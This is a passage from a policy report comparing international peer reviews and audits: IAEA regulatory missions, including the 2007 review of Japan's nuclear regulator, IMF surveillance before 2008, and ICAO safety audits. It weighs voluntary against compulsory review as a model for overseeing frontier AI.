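The follow-up in February 2014 closed one of the two recommendations and 19 of the 20 suggestions. It added one new suggestion, about rules for plants moving from operation to decommissioning, and one new good practice. All five foreign reviewers had served on the first team. The IAEA prefers this for continuity, and reviewers who know the regulator can see more quickly what has changed. They are also judging the response to their own advice. The NRC completed the remaining recommendation in June 2018, almost eight years after the first mission.

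### Recent changes to the programme

The IAEA has tried to make reviews less laborious. It has cut the self-assessment questionnaire by 75%, put reviewer training courses online and worked out how to run an IRRS mission back to back with a review of radioactive waste management. The IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight* also reports that regulators who met in October 2023 called for countries that have already hosted two full rounds to have later missions on fewer topics, chosen through a gap analysis. That would save effort, but a host with much influence over the analysis could direct reviewers away from its weak points.

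Hosts find that the reviews take a lot of work. The NRC questioned foreign regulators that had recently hosted a second or later mission, and Gavrilas reported that nearly all had found it at least as demanding as the first. Some could not reuse their old self-assessments because the questions, the standards or their own laws had changed. The host also pays the team's travel costs.

NRC staff considered asking the IAEA for a mission that covered only new technologies, such as advanced reactors and fuels. The IAEA replied that it could not support one, because it designed the service to review types of facility and its standards are not limited to new technologies. For the missions that were still possible, the staff proposed leaving out advanced reactors and fusion, partly because specific standards for them were lacking. Reviewers who work from a reference standard can say least about the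 newest technology, which is a problem for reviews of frontier AI because almost all of it is new.

According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the NRC's commissioners decided on 18 November 2025 to limit the mission to radioactive materials and to send the request to the IAEA three years later. The staff had allowed about two years between a request and a visit, which suggests a mission around 2030. By then, about 16 years will have passed since an IRRS team last examined how the NRC regulates reactors.

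The IAEA has also submitted to a review itself. A member of its own staff regulates the use of radiation at its laboratories in Austria and Monaco. In the first such mission to an international organization, ten regulators from ten countries spent ten days reviewing the agency's internal safety rules. The IAEA reported that the team found a well-established system but asked the agency to check whether the regulator had enough people and money, draw up an inspection programme and consider formal safeguards for the regulator's independence. These faults are common among small regulators, and the agency deserves credit for publishing them. Two of the team's members were IAEA staff, however, so the review was not wholly external.

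### Three other nuclear arrangements

Since the early 1980s, the IAEA has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to examine individual power plants. A team made up largely of people who run plants in other countries spends about three weeks at one site, reviewing areas such as maintenance, training and the conduct of control room operators. As with an IRRS mission, the government must invite the team and the findings are not binding, but OSART reviews the company that runs the plant rather than the authority that regulates it. Where a country has hosted OSART missions, IRRS reviewers receive the reports before they arrive, so they can use evidence from a plant when they question its regulator.

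By contrast, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, requires its parties to take part in peer review. According to the NRC, each party must submit a national report, review the reports of others, answer their questions and attend the review meetings, which normally take place every three years. The other parties do not visit the country, so they depend on what its government chooses to report, and they cannot penalize a poor answer. The meetings can still create pressure. In 2022 the NRC's commissioners told their staff how to answer questions from other parties about hosting an IRRS mission, and ordered the study that led to the 2025 decision. The parties have been less willing to accept stricter duties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the treaty to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site,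 but in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Unlike the reviews, safeguards inspections rest on rights of access. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let inspectors check their nuclear material accounts, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. A state can object to a particular inspector but cannot lawfully turn all of them away. When North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites in 1993, the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors have no comparable mandate over safety, so they may confirm that all of a reactor's fuel is accounted for even if the regulator overseeing it is incompetent.

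### Why the reviews stayed voluntary

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, tried to make safety reviews systematic. That June, he proposed to a ministerial conference that IAEA experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years, and that national regulators also undergo regular reviews. Governments would have had to consent to the system in advance, but no longer to each visit. The action plan that member states approved in September dropped random selection and kept reviews voluntary. It encouraged countries with nuclear power to host IRRS missions regularly and an OSART mission within three years.

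Several European governments, including Germany's, had wanted firmer commitments. The United States, China and India were among the countries that preferred to keep reviews voluntary. They argued mainly that each state is responsible for nuclear safety on its own territory, a principle that the IAEA's own standards affirm. Countries with large nuclear industries also trusted their own regulators' judgment more than a visiting team's, and did not want to reveal commercial or security information about their plants.

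Trevor Findlay, a scholar of nuclear governance, criticized this reliance on countries to volunteer in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012), a study of the IAEA. If a review depends on an invitation, the countries that most need one can avoid it. The American record supports a milder version of his point. The NRC is a well-staffed regulator that sends its own experts on missions abroad, yet the gap between the first two missions it hosts will be about twice the recommended interval.

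Defenders of the voluntary system reply that it makes regulators more candid. A regulator that has asked for advice has a reason to list its own faults, and its staff can speak freely to colleagues who cannot punish them. The IRRS procedure depends heavily on this candour, because reviewers decide what to look at mainly from the regulator's self-assessment. But an invitation does not ensure frankness. Gavrilas proposed that the NRC write papers before its next mission to explain why American rules that differ from the IAEA's are still adequate, partly to prepare a "focused and consistent message for interviews". The staff would also decide which security matters to withhold from the reviewers. Candour probably depends less on who requested a review than on the consequences of a bad finding. Governments dispute FATF ratings for months because poor ratings can lead to grey-listing, while an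 IRRS recommendation leads at most to a follow-up visit, which the host may decline to request.

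## What did the 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator find?

Japan hosted an IRRS mission in June 2007, in the second year of the service and less than four years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The IAEA's mission report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), called the regulator "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear power. It does not support the common account that the IAEA warned Japan at the time that its regulator lacked independence, and that Japan ignored the warning. The reviewers did warn that Japanese inspectors could not inspect freely, and Japan had still not changed the law on this when the next mission came in 2016.

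### A regulator inside the energy ministry

Japan usually reformed its nuclear regulation after something had gone wrong. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the agency's 2015 report on Fukushima, traces this pattern back to the 1970s. A radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* led parliament to create the Nuclear Safety Commission, a panel of senior advisers, in 1978. After a 1999 accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers, parliament passed stricter laws on inspections and emergencies. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, was found to have falsified safety records. Parliament then set up the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization to carry out some of the inspections.

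The IAEA reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which dated from a general reorganization of the Japanese government in January 2001. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) became responsible both for the country's energy supply, including nuclear power, and for licensing nuclear plants. The government placed NISA inside METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which managed nuclear energy policy. NISA examined each licence application, the Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work, and the minister signed the licence. By 2007, about 350 people at NISA worked on nuclear safety, with 460 more at its support organization and 110 at the commission.

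### Six days in Tokyo

The review team consisted of ten regulators from nine countries, supported by IAEA staff. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led it, with Jukka Laaksonen of Finland as his deputy. The other members came from Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. A smaller group had spent four days in Tokyo in February going through NISA's self-assessment and choosing topics for discussion.

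The main mission lasted from 25 to 30 June. For the first three days, the reviewers mostly listened to presentations by Japanese officials and discussed them in two parallel groups. On Thursday, four of them travelled to TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant to watch an inspection and visit the inspectors' local office. The others stayed in Tokyo and interviewed the Nuclear Safety Commission, the energy agency and representatives of the industry. The team gave NISA a draft report at lunchtime on Friday and presented its conclusions on Saturday.

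The reviewers had one day to see the regulator at work, at one plant other than Fukushima Daiichi. In July, less than three weeks after their visit, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. They did not mention the earthquake in the final report, which the IAEA issued in December.

Japan had limited the mission to the safety of nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. The team reviewed the law, the regulator's duties and organization, licensing, safety assessment, inspection, rule-making and management, but not emergency planning.

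### What the reviewers misjudged

The team assessed NISA against GS-R-1, the IAEA's requirements for national regulators until GSR Part 1 replaced them in 2010. Paragraph 2.2 required a regulator to be "effectively independent of organizations or bodies charged with the promotion of nuclear technologies" and of those responsible for the plants. The aim was to let regulators make decisions "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety".

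The team's reasoning on NISA's independence takes up only a few lines. The reviewers noted that METI and its energy agency also promoted nuclear energy, but that the law required the minister to put safety first if the two aims conflicted. They concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, as GS-R-1 required. Their only formal finding on the subject, Suggestion S1, repeated this conclusion and added that the situation "could be reflected in the legislation more clearly in future". They did not ask Japan to move NISA out of the ministry or change how it worked, and parliament could have satisfied S1 by adding a sentence to a law.

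This was probably a misjudgment, because the same report contained evidence for the opposite view. The minister who was supposed to put safety first also ran energy policy. METI's general personnel rules applied to NISA's staff numbers. METI had recruited one of NISA's two main staff groups, the "policy makers", after university, and they moved between its departments during their careers. An official who was strict with the nuclear industry might later have to work for the people who promoted it. The reviewers treated this rotation only as a possible loss of expertise. Before the mission, the IAEA had asked for specific examples of how NISA dealt with the energy agency, but the team cited no case in which NISA had prevailed over that agency or the minister.

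In the reviewers' defence, GS-R-1 required the regulator to be effectively independent but did not require it to be in a separate ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, also gave a second opinion, though the minister only had to consider it.

After the accident, Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which worked for about six months. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the company it is supposed to control. The 2007 verdict concerned NISA's independence from the energy agency, so this conclusion does not directly contradict it. GS-R-1 also required independence from plant operators, but the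 reviewers gave no explicit verdict on that.

If anything, the reviewers worried that NISA was too forceful with operators. They had the impression that it tended to "direct and overrule" operators when it should have listened to them, and they advised it to build more trust. They also praised as best practice NISA's programme for managing its relationships, including meetings between its director general and the presidents of the power companies. This advice was consistent with GS-R-1, which called for mutual respect between regulators and operators. But a regulator can dictate small technical decisions and still give way on expensive ones, and the team had little chance during a short visit to find out whether NISA did this.

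In its later history of Japan's regulatory framework, the IAEA describes NISA's position inside the energy agency. It says the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its laws, but omits the mission's finding that NISA was effectively independent.

The reviewers were also too mild about severe accidents. They reported that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because the Japanese considered their plants safe enough already. NISA had strongly urged operators to prepare for such accidents, but the preparations remained voluntary. The reviewers responded with Suggestion S8, that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, which a regulator could easily read as approval.

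A Japanese guide of 1977 covered a total loss of power lasting only about 30 minutes, according to *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2021), the English version of a 2011 article by Toshio Morimoto, a nuclear consultant, and Tetsuo Sawada, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The United States began to require protection against longer blackouts in 1988. Japan discussed a similar change but, under its voluntary approach, left longer blackouts to the power companies, partly because its electricity supply was so reliable. The tsunami of March 2011 caused a longer blackout at Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA did not publish its safety guide on managing severe accidents until 2009, which may partly explain why the 2007 team did not go further.

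### What they warned of and Japan left undone

The report contains 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices. The recommendations covered six subjects.

| Subject | What the team recommended in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Division of work | Clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission; give NISA the main responsibility for regulations and guides |
| Staff | Train inspectors in how plants operate and manage quality; work out the minimum number of staff NISA needs |
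| Learning from events | Say which minor events operators must report; make sure operators learn from other plants, including foreign ones |
| Operators' safety programmes | Require them to cover human error and organization as well as equipment |
| Inspection and enforcement | Let inspectors inspect at any time; clarify when NISA may close a plant for poor performance |
| NISA's own management | Put its quality management system into practice |

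None of these recommendations concerned independence, severe accidents or tsunamis. The one about inspectors mattered most for later reform, although the team did not list it among the five priorities in its summary.

Japanese law fixed the type and frequency of inspections. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but could question staff and request certain information only during set periods. Outside those periods, they sometimes relied on what the reviewers called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. GS-R-1 required continuing inspections, both announced and unannounced. The team therefore recommended that NISA ensure its inspectors had the authority to inspect, interview people and request documents at any time.

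Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the next IRRS mission, said in January 2016 that the 2007 mission had raised the inspection issue but Japan had never acted on it. The Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), which reported his remark, added that the inspection law had remained mostly unchanged even after the accident. Japan clearly ignored this warning, but it concerned inspectors' powers, not the regulator's independence. Part of the difficulty was that the team had addressed the recommendation to NISA, which could not change the law by itself. NISA had begun to let inspectors make observations outside the set periods, but this was no substitute for legal authority.

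Freer inspections would probably not have prevented the accident. Morimoto and Sawada attributed it mainly to a failure to plan for large tsunamis and long blackouts. They thought stricter rules on blackouts could have led to better inspections of the plants' emergency procedures, and so to a more reliable response by the operators. But they thought the accident might have happened anyway.

A follow-up mission would have shown whether Japan had acted on the findings. Under the IAEA's current guidelines, it would have been due between 2009 and 2011. In October 2011, Morimoto and Sawada wrote that Japan had not yet applied for one, so it had not applied before the accident. NISA's leadership had also changed. Its director general, Kenkichi Hirose, attended the final meeting on 30 June 2007, but his successor took over in July, and another followed in July 2009. The 2007 team had suggested that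 NISA reconsider how often it rotated staff, particularly senior managers. By comparison, members of the French regulator's governing council serve for six years.

### What lay outside the review

The 2007 report does not mention tsunamis. The reviewers listed eight IAEA reference documents on regulators, management systems and general safety principles. The list did not include the IAEA's standards on choosing sites and on flood hazards at coastal plants, both published in 2003. The mission was supposed to review NISA, not estimate how high a wave might reach at Fukushima Daiichi.

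Japanese seismologists did not agree on the danger either. The government's inquiry into the accident examined the earlier research in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. In 2002 an official earthquake research body warned that an earthquake causing a major tsunami could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2006 a government panel left such earthquakes out of its disaster planning because none had been recorded off Fukushima. TEPCO estimated that there was about a one in 10,000 chance each year of a tsunami higher than its plant was designed for, and concluded that the risk was not high.

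The reviewers could not have settled this dispute in six days, but they could have asked how NISA handled it. Any review of safety assessment should cover how the regulator responds to new evidence of danger. Before the mission, the IAEA had asked NISA to explain what it did when a new standard suggested that older safety margins were too small, citing Japan's revised earthquake guide as an example. In their final report, the reviewers mentioned the new earthquake guides only as a good use of risk information.

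The reviewers came closer to the problem in two other passages. They observed that foreign accidents, and Japanese ones that attracted little public attention, had usually led to no countermeasures. Their recommendation on this covered events at other plants but not new earthquake research. They also noted that NISA had no arrangements for resolving internal disputes and no formal system for staff to raise concerns, but made no recommendation or suggestion about this. Morimoto and Sawada later named the lack of a formal process for reviewing dissenting expert opinions as one of three root causes of the accident. They thought such a process could have led NISA to revise its tsunami assumptions sooner, since some experts had reportedly objected to them.

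The scope of the 2007 review did not include emergency planning. After the accident, investigators blamed poor crisis management, among other failings.

### The missions of 2016, 2020 and 2026

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. This reform was almost entirely a response to the Fukushima accident. The 2007 reviewers had found NISA independent enough within the industry ministry.

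The next mission took place from 10 to 22 January 2016. Its scope included research reactors, fuel factories, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness as well as power plants, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The team had 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff (IAEA, 2016). The team found that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency, and praised it for quickly adopting the lessons of Fukushima on natural hazards and severe accidents.

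The team mainly criticized Japan's inspections. Its leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, told reporters in Tokyo that the rules on inspection were still "very complex and very rigid". Jamet had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the final meeting of the 2007 mission, almost nine years earlier. His team urged Japan to amend the law, and the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism.

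In 2020 a follow-up team spent eight days in Japan. The IAEA (2020) reported that the NRA now had an inspection programme that allowed unannounced inspections at any time, as the 2007 team had recommended. The NRA had also begun to review its regulations and guides systematically. Morimoto and Sawada had named the lack of such reviews as another root cause of the accident.

The accident and the 2016 review probably both contributed to the inspection reform. Most likely, the accident gave Japan a new regulator willing to press for more powers and a public that expected stricter oversight, while the reviewers identified a law that still needed to change. The accident alone does not explain the reform, because nearly five years later Japan had set stricter safety requirements for power companies but had barely changed the law on inspecting them. That change came within four years of the 2016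 review. The first mission had made much the same recommendation before the accident, without success.

The most recent mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent its report to Japan on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). In a statement to the IAEA's board, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) said the agency had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership". The NRA's position outside METI is stronger evidence that the regulator has become more independent, because the statement is Japan's own summary and the 2007 team had also judged the regulator's independence favourably.

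## What changes when a treaty makes the review compulsory?

Japan had not asked for a follow-up to its 2007 review by the time of the Fukushima accident, and the IAEA could not insist on one. By contrast, members of the IMF and of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, accept a duty to receive reviewers. Almost every country now undergoes both reviews. But governments are only obliged to take part, and before the 2008 financial crisis the IMF's reviewers regularly visited the most powerful countries without challenging them.

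### The IMF's yearly consultation

The obligation comes from Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty. Under the April 1978 version, each member must supply the information the Fund needs for surveillance, its word for monitoring members' economies, and "shall consult with it" on exchange rate policy when the Fund asks. The IMF reads this broadly, and its *Factual Statements* describe a mandate that also covers economic and financial policy.

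IMF economists visit each country, usually once a year, to collect data and question government and central bank officials. They typically also meet members of parliament, businesses, trade unions and civil society groups. They then write a report for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. The Board discusses the report, and the IMF completes the consultation by sending the Board's views to the government. Countries that borrow from the IMF may wait up to 24 months between consultations, since it also reviews their policies as a condition of the loan.

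The Fund's own staff conduct the review, so other governments take part only at the Board, where votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy and the United States has about a sixth of the total. The staff also have no equivalent of FATF's 40 Recommendations. The IMF (2022) instructs them to use their judgment about what to cover and not to treat its guidance as a checklist. They can pursue a new danger as soon as they notice it, but no fixed list requires them to ask about one they have overlooked.

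*IMF surveillance* (2018), by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the Fund and the World Bank, explains that a government does not have to follow the advice. Since January 2013, IMF staff have been able to use the consultation to raise any effects of a member's policies abroad that may threaten global stability. But the IMF says a member has no obligation to change policies that promote its own stability, even if they hurt other countries.

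Some governments do not even consult on time. The IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose consultations are more than 18 months late, most recently as of 30 June 2026. Argentina went without a completed consultation from 2006 to 2016, and a dispute over the exchange rate delayed China's consultation for almost three years. A government that stays away breaches the treaty, whereas a voluntary scheme creates no obligation to breach, but in practice the IMF relies mainly on embarrassment to bring the government back.

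### What the IMF missed before 2008

The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 to assess its work independently of its management. The office later examined IMF surveillance between 2004 and 2007, when the risks behind the financial crisis were building in the United States and Europe. It judged the staff on whether they had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis, not on whether they had predicted the crisis or its timing. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) concluded that the staff had not warned the countries at the centre of the crisis or the rest of the membership.

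The IMF had praised the United States for its light regulation of finance. It encouraged Germany and Canada to let their banks innovate more, and criticized restrictions, some of which later helped to protect them. Its staff first analysed subprime mortgages, which American lenders gave to people with poor credit, in a July 2007 report, more than six months after the problems surfaced. Iceland's banks had grown from about the size of the country's economy in 2003 to almost ten times the size of the economy, but in its 2007 consultation the IMF did not treat this as an urgent danger and called the country's prospects "enviable". An internal task force chose the 2006 report on the United States as an example of best practice.

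Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, did warn a conference of central bankers in August 2005 that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to a crisis. The IMF put the speech on its website, but the evaluators found that it influenced neither the Fund's work programme nor its main publications.

In a written reply to the evaluation, IMF staff argued that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in the United States and Britain but misjudged how much they mattered to the financial system as a whole (IMF, 2011). This is a fair but limited defense, because a government has little reason to act on a danger that its reviewers list and then play down. In 2007, the IAEA's team in Japan did something similar with severe accidents.

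### Why the staff did not challenge large members

According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, teams covering advanced economies usually received the data they requested, but they ignored or misread much of what was already available. Most team members were macroeconomists who shared the belief that financial markets would largely correct themselves. They also deferred to the American and British authorities, whose central banks had better access to bank data and employed many highly qualified economists. The evaluators called this "perhaps a case of intellectual capture".

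Fear for their careers also kept staff quiet. Several senior officials told the evaluators that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and many economists expected the IMF's management to side with a large country against its own team. One said "you're owned by these governments". A few governments had asked the Fund to replace team members. Staff throughout the organization knew about these cases, which may have discouraged others from speaking up.

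The United States did not need to press IMF staff to change their conclusions, and staff and managers reported no overt attempt to do so. Officials in some other large advanced economies did press them to tone down criticism. Staff felt freer to be blunt with smaller countries. For example, the same unit of the IMF's European department covered Ireland and Britain, and it warned Ireland about property market risks that it did not raise with Britain.

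The IMF also had a regular exercise, started in 2001, to identify countries heading for a crisis, but it covered only emerging economies. Using data from September 2007, the IMF rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and Board members had suggested as early as 2003 that the IMF include advanced economies. The evaluators could not fully establish why it did not, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments. When the IMF finally built a version for advanced economies in 2009 and tested it on data available in 2006, the results pointed to the United States, Britain and Iceland. The designers already knew where the crisis had struck, so the test overstates the method's accuracy, but an earlier version might still have prompted useful questions.

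Much of this evidence comes from interviews after a failure, when staff had reason to blame their superiors or the institution. But the evaluators checked it against internal documents and the views of national officials, and the different treatment of large and small countries appears in the IMF's own reports. Reviews of frontier AI would probably have a similar problem, because the countries with the leading developers also have many of the leading experts and most of the data.

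### Compulsory assessments of the financial sector

The IMF did have a more thorough review of financial regulation, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, but countries could refuse it before the 2008 financial crisis. The IMF and the World Bank created the program in 1999, after a series of crises in emerging economies. Specialists examine a country's banks and their supervision, and use stress tests to estimate whether the banks could survive a shock. The United States turned down repeated requests for an assessment between 2004 and 2007.

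The evaluators regretted this refusal but doubted that an assessment would have exposed the problem. Britain did accept a follow-up in February 2006. The team noticed the growth of subprime lending and the banks' reliance on borrowing from financial markets, but described the British banking system as one of the strongest among advanced economies. The Swiss assessment of May 2007 was better and raised concerns about heavy borrowing by the two largest banks. IMF staff then played down the dangers to the wider financial system in that year's Article IV report.

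In September 2010 the IMF's Executive Board made financial stability assessments compulsory under Article IV for members with systemically important financial sectors (IMF 2010). The requirement first applied to 25 jurisdictions. In December 2013 the IMF began to give more weight to financial links between countries when choosing jurisdictions (IMF, *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*). This raised the number to 29, each assessed every five years. In a policy paper the month before, *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2013), the IMF had conceded that the original programme had "severe limitations as a tool".

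Making the review compulsory closed the gap in coverage, but reviewers still deferred somewhat to governments. In a background paper for its 2014 evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the main messages of the 2010 assessment of the United States largely agreed with the views of the American authorities, although the IMF had criticized American policy frankly elsewhere, including in Article IV consultations. The paper judged six of the new compulsory assessments generally sound technically, although some left out important subjects or gave advice that did not suit the country. It concluded that the IMF's financial analysis had improved but that "the core weaknesses remain". The full evaluation advised the IMF to concentrate on the five to seven most important financial centres, according to a summary by the Evaluation Cooperation Group.

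According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review*, the IMF began another review of its surveillance in 2026, after criticism from the United States, its largest shareholder, and planned to finish before its October meetings in Bangkok. One of the review's three main aims is "traction", which includes influence on governments' decisions. The Atlantic Council took this aim as a sign that the Fund had still not solved its old problem of influencing governments.

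### ICAO's audits of national aviation authorities

ICAO began voluntary audits of national aviation authorities in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999. The audits rest on a decision by ICAO's Assembly, where every member has a vote, and on an agreement that each state signs with ICAO. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, commits governments to aviation standards but does not mention the audits. An AI treaty could likewise leave the details of a compulsory review to a later decision by its members.

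The auditors examine how a state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, but they do not certify individual airlines. An annex to the convention sets out eight critical elements of a working oversight system. The scores below are global averages from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What a state must have | 2014 | 2024 |
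|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that lets officials enter premises and see records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 48.5% | 63.2% |
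| 5. Guidance and tools | Procedures, equipment and safety information for staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before a company or person may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of faults, with enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The scores measure what ICAO calls effective implementation. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, and leave out any that do not apply, such as questions on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. They mark each remaining question satisfactory or not. The formula is simple:

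Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions would therefore score 70%. If ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, it counts the answer as unsatisfactory, so the burden of proof is on the state, as in a FATF evaluation. The mark changes only after ICAO has verified evidence of a correction. Its experts can check many legal and procedural changes remotely, but some questions require a visit.

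A single percentage lets a parliament or a neighbouring country compare regimes, which IAEA reports are not meant to allow. But every question counts equally toward the overall score, whether it concerns training records or a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for questions with a significant effect on operational safety. The averages show that states find it easier to write rules and train staff than to enforce the rules. Over ten years, scores for the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and scores for the last three by about 3.7.

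By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members at least once. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen, which are either very small or have suffered long conflicts. For Afghanistan and Iraq, the auditors examined only documents. ICAO chooses which countries to audit partly by their past results, air traffic volume and progress in correcting faults, so audits do not come at fixed intervals. Only 159 states had received an audit or other check since ICAO adopted this approach, and governments obtained ten postponements between 2022 and 2024.

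Repeated audits have produced mixed results. Among states audited more than once in the past decade, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of about 15. ICAO considers this evidence that the programme works, but the net gain is modest, and states with poor scores have the most room to improve.

### What happens when auditors find an immediate danger

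ICAO has a faster procedure for a "significant safety concern", which arises when a state lets an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. The auditors tell the government at once. A committee at ICAO headquarters then examines the evidence and gives the state a short period to respond. If the committee confirms the concern and the state has not corrected the problem, ICAO informs all its members, and if the problem persists, the public as well. The state must then prove that it has fixed the problem, and ICAO may send another team before it lifts the warning.

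ICAO can issue a warning, but it cannot ground an aircraft, withdraw a licence or fine an airline. Other states can restrict flights into their territory. The Chicago Convention gives them a legal basis for doing so, because it requires them to recognize another country's licences and airworthiness certificates only if that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

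The United States has built its own rating system on this right. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing it after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards, using a checklist organized around the same eight elements. The FAA normally sends a team, but it can use reliable findings from elsewhere instead, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*.

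A country whose oversight meets the standards is rated Category 1, and one that falls short is rated Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or sell seats on flights under an American partner's code. They may also face more inspections on the ground. If the government still does not correct the faults, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' permission to fly there, according to the programme description *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*. The ratings are public. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), dated 18 April 2025, lists Bangladesh and a shared authority for six eastern Caribbean states among those in Category 2.

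ICAO identified a significant safety concern in Thailand in early 2015, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 that December. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. A government can therefore resolve the international auditor's urgent concern and still fail a foreign regulator's wider assessment.

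The United States has also used the rating against a close economic partner, placing Mexico in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Few countries could do the same to the United States, because their markets matter much less to American airlines. The restrictions therefore reflect commercial power as well as safety, even though the assessors start from a common standard.

### How compulsory and voluntary reviews compare

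The IAEA's regulatory reviews are the best voluntary comparison.

| | IAEA regulatory review | IMF Article IV consultation | ICAO safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | States that invite a mission, on topics agreed with the host | All 191 members have the duty; a few are very late | 187 of 193 members by the end of 2024 |
| Regularity | Every ten years is recommended | Usually yearly, or up to 24 months for some borrowers | Depends on risk, with no fixed interval |
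| Who judges | Regulators from other countries | IMF staff, then a Board of members' representatives | ICAO's audit teams |
| Form of the verdict | Recommendations and suggestions | A written appraisal | A percentage score and, if necessary, an urgent warning |
| Main threat to candour | The host can leave out weak areas | Staff may defer to large members | The state has a reason to present only its best evidence |

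Compulsory reviews clearly cover more countries than voluntary ones. The United States could turn down an assessment of its financial sector in 2006, but not after 2010. It is less certain that compulsory reviews happen more regularly, because ICAO has too few auditors to visit every country often, and IMF members can fall years behind on their reviews.

Candour depends on both the government and the reviewers. A government can become more guarded when the review is compulsory, but an international body's staff should at least be free of the pressure on peers to go easy on one another. The IMF's staff were free of that pressure, but the IMF depended on the governments they were judging, and many staff kept quiet.

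ICAO's fixed questions offer some protection against this kind of deference. Auditors have to answer the same questions for a large country as for a small one, and it is hard to excuse a missing inspection record by citing the regulator's reputation. But auditors using a fixed list will find only the failures its writers thought of. A list written by IMF economists in 2004 would probably have contained little about subprime mortgages, because most of those economists did not think such loans could endanger the banking system.

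## Do international reviews change national regulation?

International reviews can change national law, especially when a poor result has consequences. Nearly every country that FATF publicly listed after 2010 adopted a strong law against terrorist financing within five years. Researchers have found much less evidence that reviews change how regulators work from day to day, and hardly any that the reviews reduce the harm regulation is supposed to prevent.

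### What would count as proof

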